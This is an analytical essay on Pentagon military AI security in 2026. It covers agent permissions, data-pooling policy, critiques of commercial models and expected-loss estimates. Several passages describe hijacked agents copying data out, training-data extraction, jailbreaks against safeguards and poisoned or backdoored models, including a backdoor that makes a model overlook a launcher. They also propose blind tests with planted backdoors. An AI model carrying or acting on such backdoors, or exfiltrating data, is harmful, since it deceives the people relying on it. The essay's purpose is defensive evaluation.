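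However, agents save the most time when they can do the whole job, and checking each agent's permissions is slow. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 103,000 agents would need more than nine years of full-time work. GenAI.mil could instead give every new agent very little access by default and reserve human review for agents that need to do all three of the following: read outside text, open sensitive files and send data out. An agent that lacks any one of these abilities is much harder to use for theft.

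Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. A password may work for months, while a credential that expires after an hour is soon useless to someone who finds it on another company's website. However, a hijacked agent can copy a folder in minutes, and an agent that can renew its own credential keeps its access for as long as it runs.

If WIRED's account is right, the most useful control in the Accenture case would have been blocking outgoing connections to all but a list of permitted addresses. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but the model behind a personal account normally runs on Anthropic's servers, so any file the agent reads may leave the network even if the agent never visits a risky website. Such a list could have stopped both transfers, but it would be inconvenient because programmers regularly download components from the internet. An agency can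 keep checked copies of common components on its own servers, though some that programmers need will always be missing. The list also can't stop data from leaving through a permitted service such as email.

Strict blocking works better when staff have a good alternative. Before GenAI.mil, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI, by Mazol's estimate, mostly through tools built in-house. The growth since then suggests that staff will use an approved service if it is good enough. Documents they upload there instead of to a public chatbot stay on servers that the Pentagon has checked. But approval takes time, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost nine months after Gemini. An assistant that drafts memos also doesn't replace one that writes code and sets up servers, so a contractor with a deadline may still be tempted to use a personal account.

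If these controls fail, logs can show what happened, but only if each agent has its own identity. When an agent uses a person's login, the log attributes the agent's actions to that person. If each of the 180,000 weekly sessions involved 20 actions, the logs would also gain 3.6 million entries a week, far more than staff could read. Software would have to flag suspicious activity, such as an agent opening files unrelated to its task or an account working through the night for two months.

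## The dispute over pooling more data for military AI, 2024–2026

Narrow permissions make an AI agent safer, but they also keep data from people who have a good use for it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided that withholding data was a greater danger for the Pentagon than loosening those limits. Some critics of his policy want to keep commercial models out of military AI, while others accept the models but worry about the people using them.

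### Blocked data as the greater danger

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, released on 12 January, gave the services and agencies 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. The catalogues must show, at every classification level, what each office holds and how other systems can connect to it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, can "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose" if this is "consistent with security guidelines". Anyone who refuses a request from his office has seven days to justify the refusal to the technology chief, Emil Michael. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

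Hegseth argues that the United States has two decades of combat and intelligence data that no rival can copy, but gets little from it. "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it," he wrote. He also sees military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which could mean AI that behaves as intended or offices that agree with one another. Goldman, an NSA strategist, and Grossman, a University of Chicago data scientist, take a similar view of the stakes, calling superior analysis "the critical element" in operations.

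The 9/11 Commission had complained that officials faced punishment for sharing too much information but not for sharing too little. Hegseth set out to change that. In a speech in Texas, he called "data hoarding" a national security risk and said officials who kept blocking access could lose their jobs, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. But he may have created the opposite imbalance. Officials now have to justify a refusal within a week but don't have to justify an approval, so the easiest course is to approve requests without examining them.

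Under the strategy, each office keeps its own data instead of moving it into a single store, and lists it in "federated" catalogues so that other offices can find it. The catalogues would still be valuable to a thief. The first intruder at OPM took manuals describing the agency's systems, and a complete set of catalogues would be a much better guide to the Pentagon's data.

### The 5% figure

The claim that the Pentagon uses only about 5% of its operational data was repeated in 2026, but no public source seems to explain how anyone measured this. The strategy contains no percentage, and Hegseth gave none when he complained that too much data was "stranded". Similar figures have circulated for years. Government Executive's *There's a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon's New Strategy* (2019) quotes a man who had pulled terabytes of data from one of the Army's Bradley armoured vehicles. He said that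 "these industries" use less than 1% of their data, and the article gives no method for that figure either.

Such a figure depends almost entirely on what someone counts. Suppose an agency has 100 gigabytes of written reports, a million in all, and 1,900 gigabytes of drone video, which run for 950 hours. If its analysts read every report and watch none of the video, they use 5% of the data by volume but 100% of the reports. The unwatched video may also be of little use, since most of it may show empty roads.

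The complaint behind the 5% claim has better support than the number itself. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers, concluded that most parts of the Defense Department lacked a unified approach to managing and sharing data. Craig Martell, a former Pentagon AI chief, told AFCEA that much of the stored data may be inaccessible or in the wrong format. The Pentagon could replace the 5% claim with a measurement by picking 1,000 data sets at random from the new catalogues and counting those that someone outside the owning office had opened in the past year.

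### The case against commercial models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the military may need to insulate its AI and citizens' personal data from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker works at Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app.

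Khlaaf and colleagues think policymakers worry too much about AI helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about surveillance and targeting, which militaries already use AI for. They point to Israeli systems such as Lavender, which used personal data to pick targets in Gaza and, in their account, contributed to a high civilian death toll. Those systems weren't foundation models, but they expect foundation models to repeat the pattern. Their conclusion rests on several premises that we can check against later research.

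| Premise in 2024 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commercial models contain personal data that an enemy could use to find and track people | Plausible, but a data broker is probably still a better source |
| Attackers can extract training data just by querying a model, and nothing reliably prevents it | Mostly held up, especially for text that appears many times |
| Nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model, so it could hide a backdoor | Stronger than in 2024, though there are no known cases outside the laboratory |
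| Attackers can always get past a model's safeguards, with methods that work on every model | Weaker, because the newest models resist far more attacks |
| Neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data | Aged badly |

The evidence for the first premise was weak even in 2024. Khlaaf and colleagues cite people who used smart glasses to identify strangers. A face-recognition service found web pages about each stranger, and a language model extracted the name and job from those pages. Removing personal data from the model's training would therefore not have prevented the identifications. However, Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend restricting the flow of personal data, and the Duke team's purchases from brokers support that recommendation.

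The later extraction of nearly a whole book from a commercial model supports Khlaaf and colleagues' second premise, and differential privacy still has serious drawbacks as a remedy. But they go too far when they argue that keeping a model's parameters secret is futile because attackers can extract those too. The study they cite recovered only part of a commercial model.

Poisoning is their best argument. The later experiments with 250 documents, and those with agents whose backdoors survived further training, both strengthened it.

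The last premise matters because it makes commercial models look easy to give up. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that senior NSA officials wanted to keep Anthropic's Mythos model after Hegseth had banned the company's products. They argued that detecting and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. A flaw that nobody has recorded can't be in a model's training data. The NSA was allowed to keep using Mythos experimentally. A strict separation would have deprived the Pentagon of one of its better defences.

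### Assistants and security habits

Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on physics and defence, makes a different objection in his Foreign Policy In Focus article *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*. He cites research finding that people often disclose more to a chatbot than to a person or a questionnaire, particularly when the chatbot feels anonymous and nonjudgmental. Staff who paste text and upload files every day stop noticing that they are handing over information, and eventually some of them will hand over something they shouldn't. Cody doubts that training can prevent this among millions of users, and thinks that China and Russia need only wait for discipline to slip.

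He concedes that the rollout has not caused a catastrophic breach so far. His War Thunder example also fits poorly. Military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted documents on the video game's forums, but they did it to win arguments about weapons, more out of vanity than habit. The research on disclosure may not apply to GenAI.mil either, since staff who use it presumably know that their employer can see what they type.

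His doubts about training are hard to test because the Pentagon has provided so little. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that GenAI.mil had trained more than 30,000 people, equal to about 2.5% of its users. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that in December the department was still creating "very basic" required training.

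Approved assistants could also improve habits by drawing people away from public chatbots. The Pentagon could find out which effect is larger by counting "spills", cases where someone puts secret material on an unclassified system. If spills per thousand staff rose faster in units that adopted GenAI.mil early than in those that adopted it late, Cody would have a strong case. The count should include uploads to public chatbots, since approved assistants might prevent those.

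### One well-kept store instead of scattered copies

Some people want to pool the data and manage the pool properly. A single store gives security staff one set of labels to correct, one log to read and one system to patch. It can also remove the reason for leftover copies like those MI5 lost track of. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that "properly tagged, evaluated, and usable data" is at the core of any AI application, and that without it the Pentagon falls back on badly structured local data sets. His point is mainly about usefulness, but access controls need the same tags.

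The Pentagon's main attempt at such a store is the War Data Platform, which grew out of an older system, Advana. It draws on more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). The Pentagon plans to extend it further into classified networks, though its record so far is mixed.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined how Advana took in data from outside the financial systems. MeriTalk reports that the office in charge had connected 78 of 387 source systems without a data-sharing agreement and had given 26 of 29 privileged users access without accurate and complete request forms. Privileged users are best placed to copy a whole data store, as Snowden showed. The auditors added that the office had only "limited assurance" that the data arrived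 accurate and complete.

A senior official confirmed to DefenseScoop that an outside audit of Advana's controls for fiscal 2025 had also ended in an "adverse" opinion. The Department of War later announced a clean opinion on the War Data Platform for the period from November 2025 to June 2026. That is progress, but the auditors examined controls over financial reporting, so readers can learn little from their opinion about who can open a file of troop movements.

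Staffing is another weakness, because cuts in 2025 removed experts who knew where the department's data was and what it meant. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," an official told Defense One (2025). The Pentagon has since hired Accenture Federal Services to integrate the platform, for up to $821 million over five years. A contractor for its parent company, Accenture, reportedly ran a personal AI agent on a Pentagon system, an allegation Accenture rejects.

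### Does pooling raise or lower the expected loss?

Expected loss is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do. How pooling data changes this loss depends on whether the scattered stores hold the same records or different ones.

Suppose ten offices each keep a copy of the same personnel file, so a thief needs to steal only one, and each copy independently has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year.

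| Arrangement | Yearly chance that someone steals the file |
|---|---|
| Ten separate copies | 18% |
| One central copy, with the ten deleted | 2% |
| One central copy, with the ten kept | 20% |

Pooling helps a great deal here, but only if the offices delete their copies. The January strategy does not order them to do so, and because it makes data easier to obtain, it could well lead to more copies.

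Now suppose the ten offices hold ten different files, each of which would do one unit of damage if stolen. The expected loss is 0.2 units a year (10 × 0.02 × 1). If someone combines the files in one store, a thief takes all of them, and because of aggregation risk the damage might be 15 units instead of ten. At the same 2% chance of theft, the expected loss rises to 0.3 units a year. To be safer than the separate offices, the central store has to get its yearly risk below 1.33%, a third lower than an ordinary office's, and the audit findings on Advana give no reason to assume it would.

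Both sides can therefore cite the 2026 breach of personnel data. The Defense Manpower Data Center had pooled records on millions of people, but outsiders reached them through a file-sharing server, not the main database. On these numbers, the best policy is to merge duplicates and keep different kinds of data separate unless a particular task requires combining them.

A central data store is also a target for missiles. Stanley told Congress that Iran had attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in its war with the United States. Backups in several countries help keep data available, but each one is another copy that must be secured.

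The Pentagon could get better figures by having the same red team attack the War Data Platform and, say, 30 randomly chosen local data stores. This would show how often attackers break into each kind of system and how much data they reach, the two numbers required for the calculation.

### Can the military isolate a commercial model?

Isolation can mean running a commercial model on government servers, as the Pentagon does, or building a model independently of commercial ones. The Pentagon's approach keeps the supplier from reading soldiers' questions. It also blocks some backdoors, because one that makes an agent download an attacker's program fails on a network without internet access. But a backdoor that makes a model overlook a certain launcher would still work, because it needs no connection.

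Inspectors have little time to examine a new model before it is put to use. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and an official told The New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini in four days. Four days may be enough to run a scanner, but it is hardly enough to investigate what the scanner flags. In February 2026, the office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

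Running models on government servers also doesn't end dependence on the supplier. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear in October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for the company's models.

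Building a military model from scratch may become possible. Stanley described planned computing centres of 100 megawatts or more that could train the largest models on classified data. This would go further than letting companies adapt their existing models to that data. But a model needs an enormous amount of ordinary text to learn language, and the Pentagon would probably have to take that text from the web, which carries the same risk of poisoning. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a purely military model would still make errors and could still leak its training data.

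A blind test would show how well the present arrangement works. Researchers could send copies of approved models, some with planted backdoors, through the Pentagon's normal acceptance process. If reviewers missed most of the backdoors but the network kept them from doing harm, isolation would be good enough for many uses. It would not be good enough for targeting if planted errors reached a commander's screen.

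### What does delay cost?

The Pentagon's best evidence comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days, American forces struck 13,000 targets. Stanley credits Maven and the War Data Platform with cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region "from weeks to hours", but elsewhere in the same statement he says they cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". These may be different steps in the process, but he doesn't define either.

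Speed on this scale matters in a war because a mobile launcher may be gone within the hour. But the figures measure activity and don't measure accuracy, and part of the gain since 2003 must come from better aircraft, sensors and weapons. If a process speeds up from 500 targets a day to 1,000 and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, its daily mistakes rise from five to 20, and some of those may kill civilians.

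The benefit also varies with the task. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, as saying that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He said that automated intelligence analysis, which vendors keep promising, "doesn't exist today". Evidence from office work is mostly anecdotal. One official told a conference that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report to Congress in five years, but Fortune (2026) notes that he didn't say which report.

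American experts think China's best models are six months or less behind, so a month of security checks would use up at least a sixth of the American lead. But the argument from the race with China is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has shown how much of a lead in building models turns into an advantage in battle.

An exercise could directly measure the harm from delay. Two teams of planners would work through the same fictional campaign, one using AI and pooled data, the other using older tools. Umpires who knew the right answers would count correct targets, wrong targets and hours taken. A third team with AI but only the data its task required would show how much of the gain came from pooling.

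The Pentagon should already have some of the evidence it needs. Under the seven-day rule, Michael's office receives a justification for each refused data request, which ought to show what Stanley's office wanted and why the data's owner refused. Reviewers could revisit those cases after six months to find out which refusals had delayed an operation. They would also need to revisit a sample of approvals to check where the released data had gone.
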